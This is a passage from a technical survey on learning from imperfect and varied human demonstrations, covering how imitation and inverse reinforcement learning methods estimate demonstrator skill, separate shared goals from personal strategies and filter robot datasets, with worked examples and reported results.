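2. It trains a neural network to score every recorded state–action pair with the probability that the pair came from good behaviour. Nobody has labelled the pairs, so a formula based on the current skill estimates converts each score into a prediction of who produced the pair. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the records.
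3. It re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.
4. It repeats the scoring and the skill estimates in turn. If the estimated skills end up almost identical, it starts again from new random guesses.

If the two people supplied equal amounts of data and the learner has guessed their skills correctly, the formula in the scoring step is simple:

P(first person produced it) = 0.2 + 0.6 × score

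An action is probably good if skilled people account for more than their share of its appearances. Here the first person accounts for 68 per cent of them, so the action's score must be 0.8.

The skill update is cruder. All the other actions together make up 20 per cent of good behaviour and 80 per cent of bad behaviour. If the learner treats them as a single action, that action scores 0.2. Only the first action passes the 0.5 cut-off, so the learner changes its skill estimates from the correct values to 0.68 and 0.32. In the next round, the scores move to 1 and 0 and the skill estimates stay the same. This wrong answer fits the recordings perfectly. To exclude it, Pan and colleagues assume that some recorded pairs could come only from good behaviour and others only from bad behaviour. That may not be true in a task where skilled and unskilled people do mostly the same things.

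The restart rule also has a drawback. It rejects any run in which the variance of the estimated skills is below 0.0005, because nearly equal estimates usually mean that the learner has failed to separate good demonstrators from bad ones. Six people with skills spread evenly from 0.87 to 0.93 have a variance of about 0.0004, so the rule would reject the correct estimates for this uniformly competent team.

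### Telling which behaviour is the good one

Even with unlimited recordings, the learner can't tell which pattern is the good one. Swap "good" and "bad" throughout the example. The first person now has a skill of 0.2 and the second a skill of 0.8, and the action makes up 20 per cent of good behaviour and 80 per cent of bad behaviour:

first person: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

second person: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

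The rates are the same for this action and every other. A learner that settles on the inverted version will imitate the worst behaviour in the data.

Pan and colleagues resolve this by showing an expert five state–action pairs with their predicted labels. If most of those labels are wrong, the program reverses all the labels and its skill estimates. One query did about as well as five, and when skills varied widely, the labels were over 99.9 per cent accurate with either number. The final policy for a simulated four-legged robot scored 5,434 with one query and 6,085 with five, but the number of queries is unlikely to explain the difference, since the labels were equally good.

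One query is enough because the labels tend to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Asking five takes little extra effort, though, and guards against error when the labels are less reliable. If 90 per cent of them are correct, checking one randomly chosen pair will cause a wrong reversal one time in ten, while following the majority of five will do so less than one time in a hundred. Either way, the expert has to know the goal. Someone asked whether turning north at the front door is good or bad can't answer without knowing whether the walker likes the park.

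### How well LEOS-IL works

LEOS-IL then turns the scores into a reward, −log(1 − score), and uses it to train a policy by trial and error in a simulator. It keeps updating the scoring network with the policy's attempts and repeatedly selects the highest-scoring recorded pairs as examples of good behaviour.

Pan and colleagues tested it with six demonstrators, whose skills ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in another. For comparison, they used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy in the simulator until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. These are the scores for the four-legged robot, called Ant:

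| Method | Skills 0.1 to 0.9 | Skills 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 |
| GAIL, all recordings | 1,387 | 1,440 |
| GAIL, good behaviour only | 5,660 | 5,542 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 |

The policy that supplied the good behaviour scored 6,766 and the one that supplied the bad behaviour scored 1,266, so the methods that didn't successfully sort the data scored close to the bad policy. GAIL on all the recordings is a fairer comparison than behaviour cloning because, like LEOS-IL, it also trains in the simulator. LEOS-IL still scored more than four times as high as GAIL.

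The margin is less clear on some of the other tasks. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, behaviour cloning averaged 21 over its last five saved policies, against 305 for LEOS-IL, but behaviour cloning's best saved policy had scored 329. The low average therefore partly reflects when training stopped, although someone without access to the true reward couldn't have identified the best policy.

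When the Ant demonstrators' skills varied widely, LEOS-IL estimated each one to within about 0.001. When all the demonstrators were poorly skilled, it ranked them correctly but overestimated every one, putting the worst at 0.148 instead of 0.05. Nearly half of the pairs it marked as good were bad. Practice in the simulator corrected most of these labels, and 98 per cent of the pairs marked as good were then correct.

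For that correction, the program has to be told what fraction of the recorded pairs to treat as good. Pan and colleagues set this to the true average, 10 per cent in the low-skill test, which a real user wouldn't know. At 15 per cent, the Ant score fell from 5,932 to 3,663, and at 20 per cent it fell to 1,757. At 5 per cent it was 5,888, so a user who doesn't know the fraction should guess low.

The bigger caveat is that none of the demonstrators were people. Pan and colleagues trained an agent, saved an early copy and a final copy, and mixed state–action pairs from the two in different proportions. Every demonstrator was therefore bad in the same way, and good and bad behaviour were easy to tell apart, exactly as the method assumes. One person may fumble the grip while another overshoots the peg. The classifier will also distinguish a left-handed operator by movements unrelated to skill,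 and the model can treat that difference only as one of skill. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the method that did best on recordings from half-trained agents did worst on recordings from people, so the results for LEOS-IL may not carry over to human demonstrators.

### Declaring how far each person falls short

A learner can start from a declared limit on each person's suboptimality instead of estimating skill from the recordings. For the single walk to the café, a limit of 1 point meant the park had to be worth at least 1 point. Limits on several people can narrow the range of possible values much further.

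Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* how weaker demonstrators can add to what an expert reveals. Suppose an expert takes the direct street to the café. The park must then be worth at most 2 points, or she would have gone that way. Both values from the first section, 0.5 and 1.5 points, remain possible. Suppose also that a second person with the same goal takes the park route, and that the learner knows this person loses at most 1 point by doing so. The park must then be worth at least 1 point, which rules out 0.5. Watching more of the expert's walks could not have ruled out that value.

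The second walker is informative because they behave differently from the expert and do nearly as well. Had they also taken the direct street, or had their limit been 5 points, the learner would have gained nothing. Poiani and colleagues derive how much each demonstrator can reveal about an action that the expert avoids:

cost of the action ≤ declared limit / (expected visits to the state × probability of taking the action there)

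The expected number of visits gives later visits less weight. If someone with a limit of 1 reaches a junction once and takes a certain turn one time in ten, that turn could still lose them as many as 10 points. Learning from such people also takes more data, because the learner has to estimate how often they take rare actions. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the learner also observes a perfect expert.

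*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does away with the expert. For each person k, with a declared limit ε_k, the learner requires

(best total possible under R) − (person k's total under R) ≤ ε_k

and keeps the rewards that meet this condition for everybody. A person's total is the sum, over all state–action pairs, of how often they visit the pair times its reward. The conditions are therefore linear in the reward, and standard software can solve them together. If the person on the direct street might be losing up to half a point, the park can be worth at most 2.5. Together with the park walker's limit, this puts its value between 1 and 2.5, although neither person needs to have chosen the best route.

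### What the limits guarantee

All the guarantees assume that no person's declared limit is too small. Under this assumption, adding a person never enlarges the set of possible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the set contains a reward under which the new person would perform worse than their limit allows.

One recovery theorem applies when the demonstrators as a group come close to ideal behaviour. It compares how often a mixture of demonstrators, in any proportions, visits each state–action pair with how often the best policy does. Under every reward left in the set, the best policy's suboptimality is at most the total of these differences plus the average of the demonstrators' limits, weighted by the same proportions. If some mixture is close to ideal and its members have small limits, the best policy is therefore close to optimal under every remaining reward.

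Another theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be near-optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, the limit on some demonstrator's shortfall rules that reward out and is close to the person's actual shortfall. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but we need to know quite precisely how bad they are.

Neither theorem picks out a single reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every demonstrator optimal, so it always stays in the set. To get a more useful reward, the method chooses the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

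### When the majority is wrong

The same paper constructs cases in which other approaches fail. The first concerns methods that find the most probable reward under the Boltzmann model, with a fixed β for each person. Suppose there are two actions. One good demonstrator with β = 5 picks the right one 90 per cent of the time, and several poor demonstrators with β = 0.5 always pick the wrong one. Each poor demonstrator has little influence, but their evidence adds up, and with nine or more of them the most probable reward favours the wrong action. With declared limits, adding poor demonstrators has no effect, because a limit of 1 doesn't constrain the reward when the two actions differ by at most 1. If the good demonstrator's limit is 0.1, the learner can't prefer the wrong action by more than about 0.11.

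The other case is aimed at methods that infer a reward from ranked demonstrations. One person takes the best action, two middling people nearly always take the second-best, and one takes the worst. The learner receives three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the first three people above the last. Two of these favour the second-best action and only one favours the best, so the most probable reward assigns all the value to the second-best. Adding comparisons between the best person and the two middling ones would correct the mistake, so the case doesn't count against rankings in general.

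In the experiments, each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one of 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts in a grid of 400 squares. The researchers measured how suboptimal the truly best policy looked under the inferred reward, a figure that should ideally be zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this figure fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with declared limits, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the Boltzmann-based method.

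The researchers also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required a sequence of tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" where another was needed. The model scored a correct answer above an almost correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The Boltzmann-based method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance. Both experiments support the idea that people with complementary gaps can together reveal a goal that none of them fully achieves. However, every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, so the experiments didn't test whether anyone could declare useful limits for people of different skill.

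### If a declared limit is too small

Suppose the park is worth half a point, so the park walker loses 1.5 points, but someone declares a limit of 0.2 on that loss. The learner then infers that the park is worth at least 1.8 points, which rules out the true value. In a town where the park route is only one step longer, the learner will choose that route, and the person will lose half a point every time.

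Nothing in the result would show that the limit was wrong. The person on the direct street, with a limit of half a point, still allows any park value up to 2.5, so the two limits appear to agree. Limits can never rule out every reward, because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies all of them. More recordings of the same people won't restore the true value.

When the limits are unknown, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the learner's performance on separate data. That works only if someone can judge performance independently of the inferred reward. It would be better for a team to give each demonstrator a few tasks with a known score, see how far they fall short, and set the limit somewhat above their largest shortfall. The method also lets the team declare that one demonstrator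 outperforms another by at least some margin. A reward that is the same everywhere violates that condition, so contradictory declarations can rule out every possible reward, in which case the team would know that at least one declaration was wrong.

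## Separating a shared goal from personal strategies

People of equal skill often do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them steer 30 degrees left of an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right. If a learner trains a policy to output one steering angle x by minimising squared error, and left counts as negative, the average error is

½(x + 30)² + ½(x − 30)² = x² + 900

This is smallest at x = 0, so the policy drives straight into the obstacle, which none of the people did. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because the minimum stays at x = 0.

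Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, point out that a policy that predicts a single bell curve of actions has the same flaw. Their example is a robot arm that can reach one point with several very different sets of joint angles. The average of those sets may not reach the point.

A crude remedy is to learn from one person and ignore everyone else. *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020) cites research on airline pilots who flew the same flight plan so differently that learning from a single trajectory was more practical. But a machine that has learned only one person's route has no alternative if that route is later blocked.

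### Keeping the routes apart

A mixture policy predicts several bell curves, each with a weight. At the obstacle it would have one curve around −30 and another around 30, each with a weight of one half. It picks a curve at random, then draws an angle from it, so it rarely goes straight on. But if it picks again at every moment, it may start to the left and then switch to the right.

Latent-variable policies avoid this by drawing a code at the start of each trajectory and keeping it to the end. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) learns what the codes should stand for during training. It extends GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier, with a second network that predicts the code from the policy's behavior. It rewards the policy when the prediction is correct, so the policy has to behave differently under each code while still resembling the demonstrations. The natural way to do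 both is to use one code for each driving style in the data.

Li and colleagues recorded 80 trajectories of a person in a driving simulator passing another car on the left or the right. Without any labels, the second network assigned 81.9 per cent of the recorded state–action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4 per cent for a standard clustering method and 90.8 per cent for a neural network trained with labels. Plain GAIL mixed the two styles. Its car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, probably because the classifier scored each moment separately and so could not detect that the whole manoeuvre made no sense.

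Li and colleagues had to tell the learner that there were two codes and that both were equally common. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that when a simulator continues a particular driver's recording, a randomly drawn code may give that driver someone else's style. A successor, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from the driving recorded before the simulator takes over.

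Other latent-variable policies learn the code by compressing each demonstrated action. To distinguish K equally common routes, the code must carry at least log₂ K bits of information about the action, which is one bit for two routes. The usual training method penalises the code for carrying information. Datres and colleagues prove that the amount it can retain is inversely proportional to the penalty's weight, so a heavy penalty erases the difference between the routes. With a light penalty, the codes the policy draws at run time may be unlike those used in training.

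*Diffusion Policy* (2023) trains a network to turn random noise, in many small steps, into a sequence of actions. Different noise can lead to different routes, so diffusion policies don't need a list of routes or a code. The paper argues that the method can represent practically any distribution of actions.

Diffusion policies often end up using only one of the routes they were shown. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Push-T, a task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block started 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise and anticlockwise worked equally well, and every training batch contained equal numbers of examples of each. Of ten policies, eight turned the block in only one direction in all 50 attempts, and on average a policy used its more common direction 97.6 per cent of the time. Some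 policies mostly turned the block clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the bias didn't arise because one direction was easier.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to averaging. In training, the program adds noise to a recorded action sequence and the network learns to remove it. Robot actions have few dimensions, so noisy clockwise and anticlockwise sequences overlap, and the best prediction where they overlap is again the average. As the noise decreases, the network should separate the two directions. An exact calculation from the same demonstrations separated them and produced both in roughly equal numbers. The trained network responded to the difference only 5.6 per cent as strongly, so a slight bias was enough to send nearly every attempt in the same direction.

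The repair changes only how training pairs the noise with the actions. Within each batch, the program matches action sequences to nearby noise samples, so that one region of noise tends to lead clockwise and another anticlockwise. With this change, the response rose to 45 per cent of the exact response. In three simulated tasks with two routes each, the less common route's share of attempts rose by a factor of between 6 and 14.6.

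*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes the loss of routes to the data instead. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so each is paired with only one recorded route, and a large network can memorise these pairs. This may well happen with ordinary robot recordings, but it doesn't explain the Push-T result, where both directions started from the same position.

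Datres and colleagues identify a more general limit. A diffusion policy turns noise into actions through a continuous function. If one region of noise produces paths to the left of an obstacle and another produces paths to the right, the function must either change very sharply between them or map some noise to paths that hit the obstacle. Training methods that keep the function smooth therefore tend to lose routes.

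They also found that standard simulated robot benchmarks had few cases where one observation had several valid actions, and that a policy that predicts a single action remained competitive on them. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a policy can keep different strategies separate. Varied actions don't prove that a policy has several strategies, either. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) notes that an arm with spare joints can move them in many ways while its hand follows almost the same path.

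### What the routes have in common

A policy can reproduce both routes perfectly without explaining why the drivers took them. Suppose the next obstacle is twice as wide and steering 30 degrees either way would hit it. A learner that knew the drivers were trying to avoid a collision could steer 50 degrees, while one that had learned only the two angles would have no reason to.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, group trajectories by the reward that explains them. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first estimates the probability that trajectory i belongs to group j:

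z_ij ∝ (group j's share of the trajectories) × (product of P(a | s) under group j's reward)

The second runs inverse reinforcement learning once for each group, counting every trajectory in proportion to its z_ij, and updates the groups' shares.

Suppose the people walking to the café fall into two equally common groups, one that wants only to arrive and one that likes the park. With β = 1, the first group takes the park route 12 per cent of the time and the second takes it 73 per cent of the time. If someone's trajectory contains two park walks and one direct walk, its probability is 0.12² × 0.88 ≈ 0.013 in the first group and 0.73² × 0.27 ≈ 0.144 in the second. The trajectory therefore belongs to the park group with probability 0.92, and counts as 0.92 of a trajectory when the learner re-estimates that group's reward.

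Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on a small grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from a walker who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed the program five groups, and it found two distinct policies, which the other three groups duplicated. It assigned the clear cases correctly. One trajectory fit both walkers, and the program gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the one who avoided puddles.

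In one driving experiment, a person imitated four kinds of driver, including a safe one and one who hit every car. The learner then watched a short stretch of driving without being told the driver's type. It calculated the probability that the stretch belonged to each group of recordings, averaged the groups' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and planned its driving to maximize the average reward. This worked better than learning from the new stretch alone or treating all the recordings as one driver's.

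Averaging rewards avoids the crash that averaging actions causes. If one group gives the left route 1 point and the other gives the right route 1 point, the average is half a point for each route and nothing for driving straight on, so the planner will go left or right.

Grouping has its own difficulties. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) reports that earlier methods fail to learn the rewards when several intentions share some of the demonstrations. This should be common when people want nearly the same thing. Each group also gets a separate reward, so the program doesn't record that both puddle walkers wanted to reach the same square, and it doesn't use either group's recordings to learn about the other.

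### One shared reward and one for each strategy

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, build the common part into the model. Their method, multi-style reward distillation (MSRD), assumes that

reward for strategy i = shared task reward + α_i × (strategy reward i)

where the designer chooses the weight α_i. One neural network represents the shared reward and another represents each strategy reward. For every strategy, a policy practises in the environment while the combined reward learns to score that strategy's demonstrations above the policy's attempts. This part is an existing method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). MSRD adds a penalty on large strategy rewards, so anything that several strategies have in common is cheaper to put in the shared reward.

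In one simulated test, the task was to keep a pendulum upright on a moving cart. The 20 strategies included leaning it to the left, leaning it to the right and swinging it back and forth. In another test, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling. The table shows how closely the learned task rewards correlated with the true ones.

| Task | MSRD | AIRL on all strategies together |
|---|---|---|
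| Pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| One-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |

The strategy rewards were also informative. On the pendulum task, 16 of the 20 were highest for the strategy they were learned from. But Chen and colleagues made these demonstrations by training agents on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from each other. This guaranteed that the demonstrations would fit MSRD's assumption that each demonstrator's reward is the sum of a task reward and a strategy reward, but human demonstrations may not fit it.

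They also tested MSRD with people. Ten students physically guided a robot arm to return table-tennis balls, using a push, a slice or a topspin stroke on both the forehand and the backhand. Before each stroke they watched a video showing how to do it. For every combination, the researchers kept three recordings in which the ball went back and the movement looked like the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. Its best stroke, topspin, returned 90 per cent.

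That shows the method can learn recognisable strokes from human recordings. The evidence about the shared reward is thinner. The reward averaged 1.476 for successful demonstrations and 1.284 for versions that the researchers had edited to look like misses. The difference was statistically significant, but it may have come from the editing itself, so real misses would have been a better test. The students were also told which strokes to use, and the learner was told which stroke each demonstration used, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method can find the personal strategies that people bring to a task.

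### Splitting the policy as well

MSRD requires trial runs during learning, which are impractical for a vehicle on Mars. *DROID* (Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns entirely from recordings. Like MSRD, it divides the reward into a shared part and a strategy part. It also divides the value of each action, which determines the policy, in the same way, and it penalises the strategy part of both.

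Jayanthi and colleagues used paths that 37 NASA planners designed for the Curiosity rover. They treated each planner as having a separate strategy, though each contributed paths for only two to five Martian days. On days held back from training, DROID's paths ended an average distance of 0.28 from the destination. The next best method, which cloned each planner separately, ended 2.76 away. A version of MSRD adapted to recordings ended 7.46 away, so splitting the reward alone was not enough here.

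The destination was part of the input, though, and every planner wanted to reach it. A planner's personal preferences should show more in the choice of a halfway point. DROID placed this point more accurately than any other method on the days it had trained on, but on new days its average error was 6.41, against 6.08 for the best alternative. DROID therefore generalized the shared goal to new terrain much better than it did the personal strategies.

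The planners may not have differed much in the first place. In a statistical comparison of their paths, only seven of the 666 pairs differed significantly, and five of those involved the same person. The test had so little data per planner that it could have missed real differences. It could also have picked up differences in terrain, since the planners worked on different days.

A policy can generalise well even if the reward learned with it does not. On the pendulum task, DROID's policy followed unseen demonstrations more closely than any other method's. Jayanthi and colleagues then discarded the original policies and trained new ones on the learned rewards. Those trained on DROID's reward strayed furthest from the demonstrations, although they gave the demonstrated actions the highest probability. But on the Mars data, the new policies trained on DROID's reward ended closest to the destination.

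### Allowing for people who are not good at the task

MSRD assumes that everybody performs nearly as well as possible, whatever their strategy. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, drop that assumption in a method called REPRESENT. It has three stages:

1. For each strategy, the program uses a form of AIRL to infer a rough reward and a policy, then makes the policy worse by mixing in more and more random movement.
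2. It fits a smooth curve to the way the rough reward falls as the randomness increases.
3. It trains the shared reward and the strategy rewards together, so that their sum gives every trajectory the score that the curve predicts. One penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, and another term encourages them to tell the strategies apart.

The program made the bad trajectories itself, so it can rank them by how much noise they contain. It can then learn which qualities decline as behaviour gets worse, and favour behaviour that has more of those qualities than the demonstrations do.

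Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on three simulated robots, with two strategies each. The demonstrations came from agents whose training had stopped early. The shared reward correlated with the true one at between 0.93 and 0.999, while MSRD's correlation was 0.71 at best and negative on one task. These are the true scores of the policies trained on REPRESENT's rewards:

| Robot | Demonstrations | Shared reward only | Shared plus strategy 1 | Shared plus strategy 2 |
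|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,393 | 1,692 | 1,316 | 2,893 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 1,208 | 3,540 | 3,930 | 3,861 |
| Double pendulum | 1,040 | about 9,350 | about 9,350 | about 9,350 |

All the policies beat the demonstrations they came from, although one Hopper strategy did so by only 10 per cent. The shared reward is supposed to represent the task. If it did so exactly, and training on it fully succeeded, no policy could score higher than the one trained on it, shown in the third column. But on Hopper, the policy that also followed strategy 2 scored 71 per cent higher. Either training on the shared reward did not find the best policy, or the strategy reward contained something useful for the task.

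An experiment without the penalty on strategy rewards also suggests that the split was imperfect. The penalty was meant to make the shared reward capture the task, but on Hopper, removing it slightly improved the policy trained on that reward, from 1,692 to 1,785. The two strategy policies fell to 1,090 and 2,269.

The only human demonstrations came from the experimenters, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm and move a kettle to another burner, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The two sets of demonstrations scored −122.9 and −174.5, and the policy trained on the shared reward scored −106.5. The policies that kept each strategy scored −121.9 and −169.2, so nearly all the improvement came from dropping the personal strategies. Behaviour cloning did far worse than the demonstrations, but Xue and colleagues didn't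 report results for MSRD.

### Moving value from one part to the other

MSRD, DROID and REPRESENT all explain a person's behaviour by the sum of two rewards. Take any function g of states and actions, add it to the shared reward and subtract it from every person's strategy reward:

(shared + g) + (strategy i − g) = shared + strategy i

Everybody's total is the same as before, so, as with the personal deviations in IRLEED, no number of recordings can reveal the right g.

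Suppose Ana values passing the park at 4 points and Ben values it at 1. The park route is two steps longer, so Ana takes it and Ben takes the direct street. Even if the learner has worked out both totals exactly, it can divide them in many ways:

| Shared value | Ana's personal part | Ben's personal part | Sum of squares | Sum of sizes, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 5 |
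| 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 9 | 3 |

If the machine serves only Ana and Ben, any row works. If it uses the shared value to choose a route for a newcomer, it will send them direct if that value is 1 and past the park if it is 2.5. Penalizing the squares of the personal differences from the shared value selects 2.5, the mean. If the penalty is on their absolute sizes instead, the total is the same for every shared value from 1 to 4, so the penalty doesn't determine the route.

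A third person, Cal, values the park at 1.5 points. Penalising squares now gives a shared value of about 2.2 (again the mean), while penalising sizes gives 1.5 (the median). Two of the three people take the direct street, yet a learner that penalises squares will send the newcomer past the park. Chen and colleagues call their penalty L2 regularisation, which usually means penalising squares, but their formula has no square, so for a single number it penalises size. Two engineers could therefore implement MSRD differently and reach opposite conclusions about what these people have in common.

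The number of recordings from each person can also matter, because DROID averages its penalty over all the demonstrations. If Ana and Ben are the only demonstrators, and there are three recordings of Ana for each one of Ben, a penalty on sizes puts the shared value at 4. The learner would treat Ana's taste as the goal and Ben's as a personal quirk.

This helps to explain the 0.998 correlation on the pendulum task. Some strategies leaned left and others right, so their preferences probably almost cancelled out, leaving a compromise close to the real task. If most agents had leaned left, the same penalty could have put some of that lean into the shared reward.

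### Shared habits and different goals

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all used to work beside the park and still walk that way out of habit. Each behaves as though passing it were worth 4 points. Both penalties now give a shared value of 4 and personal parts of zero, so the learner wrongly includes the park in the goal. It can't distinguish a habit that everyone has from part of the goal using the recordings alone. Adding recordings of former colleagues with the same habit would only increase its confidence in the error.

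In the table-tennis experiment, all ten students learned from the same videos, so any unnecessary movement common to the videos could have become a shared habit and entered the shared reward. To detect this, researchers would need players who had learned elsewhere, or a table set up so that the extra movement got in the way.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers shared hard constraints rather than a shared preference, while grouping unlabelled trajectories by preference. This avoids treating one person's strong preference as part of the goal. The method can still mistake a shared habit for a constraint. If nobody walks on a lawn, walking there may be forbidden, or everyone may simply prefer the path.

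People may also have different goals, and then there may be nothing useful to share. Suppose a collision is worth −1 to the safe driver and +1 to the driver who hit every car. A squared penalty gives collisions a shared value of 0. The shared reward would then give a machine no reason to avoid or cause a crash, even though both drivers had strong preferences.

A learner can look in the data for signs of whether people share a goal. When people use different strategies for one goal, their trajectories usually part and then meet again at the same end state, and one person may use either route on different days. If a barrier closes one route, people will take the other. People probably want different things if they keep ending up in different places even after a change of route, or if their personal rewards for the same outcome are large and have opposite signs.

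Reaching the same end state doesn't prove that two demonstrators share a goal, however. Both puddle walkers reached the same square, but one also wanted dry feet. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) allows that a demonstrator who switches between rewards may be doing one task in several ways or doing several tasks. It describes an earlier method that estimates the number of groups from the data, but even the right number wouldn't show whether the groups are strategies or tasks. Keeping dry is a matter of strategy for a machine that delivers parcels, but it may be part of the goal for one that accompanies an elderly person on a walk. The designer has to decide which it is before anyone can say whether a split is correct.

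When the split is uncertain, the learner can keep the whole range of possible shared values instead of relying on the penalty, much as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps a whole set of rewards. For Ana and Ben, a reasonable range would be from 1 to 4. If a town's park route is no longer than the direct one, the park is the better choice for every value in that range. If it is five steps longer, the direct street is better for every value. For detours between those lengths, the learner should ask the newcomer.

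## Filtering, correcting and ranking demonstrations

An engineer can delete the worst demonstrations, correct the recorded actions towards what people probably meant to do, or rank the demonstrations to learn what makes one better than another. Deleting works best when the remaining demonstrations still cover every situation the machine will meet. Correcting works well for small errors scattered around the right action. Ranking can produce a machine that performs better than every demonstration, but the machine then has to practise by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

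### Consistent actions and familiar states

Before deleting anything, the engineer needs a measure of quality. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, start from covariate shift, the drift that spoils cloned policies. They call a dataset good if a policy trained on it keeps to the states that the demonstrator visits. For a task of H steps, they prove a limit on the drift:

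drift ≤ (1/H) × Σ (H − t) × (mismatch at step t), summed over t = 0 to H − 1

The mismatch is the difference between the policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the policy reaches at step t. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same mismatch at the last step.

Consistent actions reduce the mismatch, because a policy can more easily learn what a person does in a state if they always do the same thing there. Wide coverage of states also helps, because it gives the policy examples to follow when it strays. But people who act erratically visit more states, so a dataset with wider coverage can have less consistent actions.

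Belkhale and colleagues separated the two effects with programmed demonstrators. In one set of recordings, random disturbances pushed the system around while the program kept choosing sensible actions. In another, the researchers added noise to the program's actions, enough to produce the same spread of states. Moderate disturbances improved the trained policies. When there were few recordings, noisy actions did much more harm than equivalent disturbances. A competent demonstrator who is pushed off course shows the machine how to recover without showing it a mistake.

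Even disturbances stop helping when they spread the recordings too thinly. Suppose a state has six dimensions, and in each one a recorded state has a 60 per cent chance of being close enough to a new state. The chance that it is close enough in all six is only 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7 per cent. By the formula Belkhale and colleagues derive, the chance that at least one recording is close enough is 38 per cent with ten recordings and 91 per cent with 50.

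They then measured human recordings of the task of fitting a square nut over a peg:

| Operators | Recordings | Variance of actions in similar states | Average steps | Success of cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient operator | 200 | 0.073 | 150 | 58% |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 0.062 | 190 | 36% |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 0.099 | 250 | 12% |
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 0.061 | 350 | 2% |

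A filter that relied on action variance alone would have ranked the inexperienced pair first. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that this pair grasped the nut in different places, and suspect that a measure calculated separately at each moment misses such differences. Ranking by demonstration length, a crude measure, put all four groups in the right order.

### Scoring recordings by how predictable they are

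Large datasets make automatic scoring attractive. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) cites DROID, a set of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its developers sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because the data made the model worse.

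Hejna and colleagues' method, DemInf, scores demonstrations by mutual information, the amount that knowing the state reveals about the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how varied they remain once the state is known. If a walker visits two corners equally often and always goes north at one and east at the other, H(A) is one bit and H(A | S) is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. The mutual information is zero if the walker chooses at random at both corners or always goes east, because in either case the corner makes no difference to the action. DemInf therefore favours people who respond predictably to the situation.

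To apply this to camera images, DemInf compresses states and actions into short lists of numbers and estimates the mutual information from how closely the recorded examples cluster. It averages this estimate over each demonstration and deletes the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Hejna and colleagues chose not to delete single steps because the exact moment when a gripper should close is hard to predict. A step-by-step filter would therefore tend to delete the grasp and keep the easy approach.

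On the simulated task of putting a can in a bin, filtering with DemInf raised the success of a cloned policy by over 10 per cent compared with using all 300 demonstrations. Of the methods tested on the nut task, only DemInf improved on using every demonstration. When a real robot arm had to put a pen in a cup, however, the full set worked slightly better than the half that DemInf kept. Half of the recordings in the full set contained deliberate mistakes, but the policy seems to have learned something useful even from the flawed ones.

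Long pauses can raise a demonstration's DemInf score, because a robot that sits still is perfectly predictable. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses before scoring. DemInf also assumes that every demonstration succeeded, so it can't replace checking whether each one did.

### Scoring recordings by their effect on the policy

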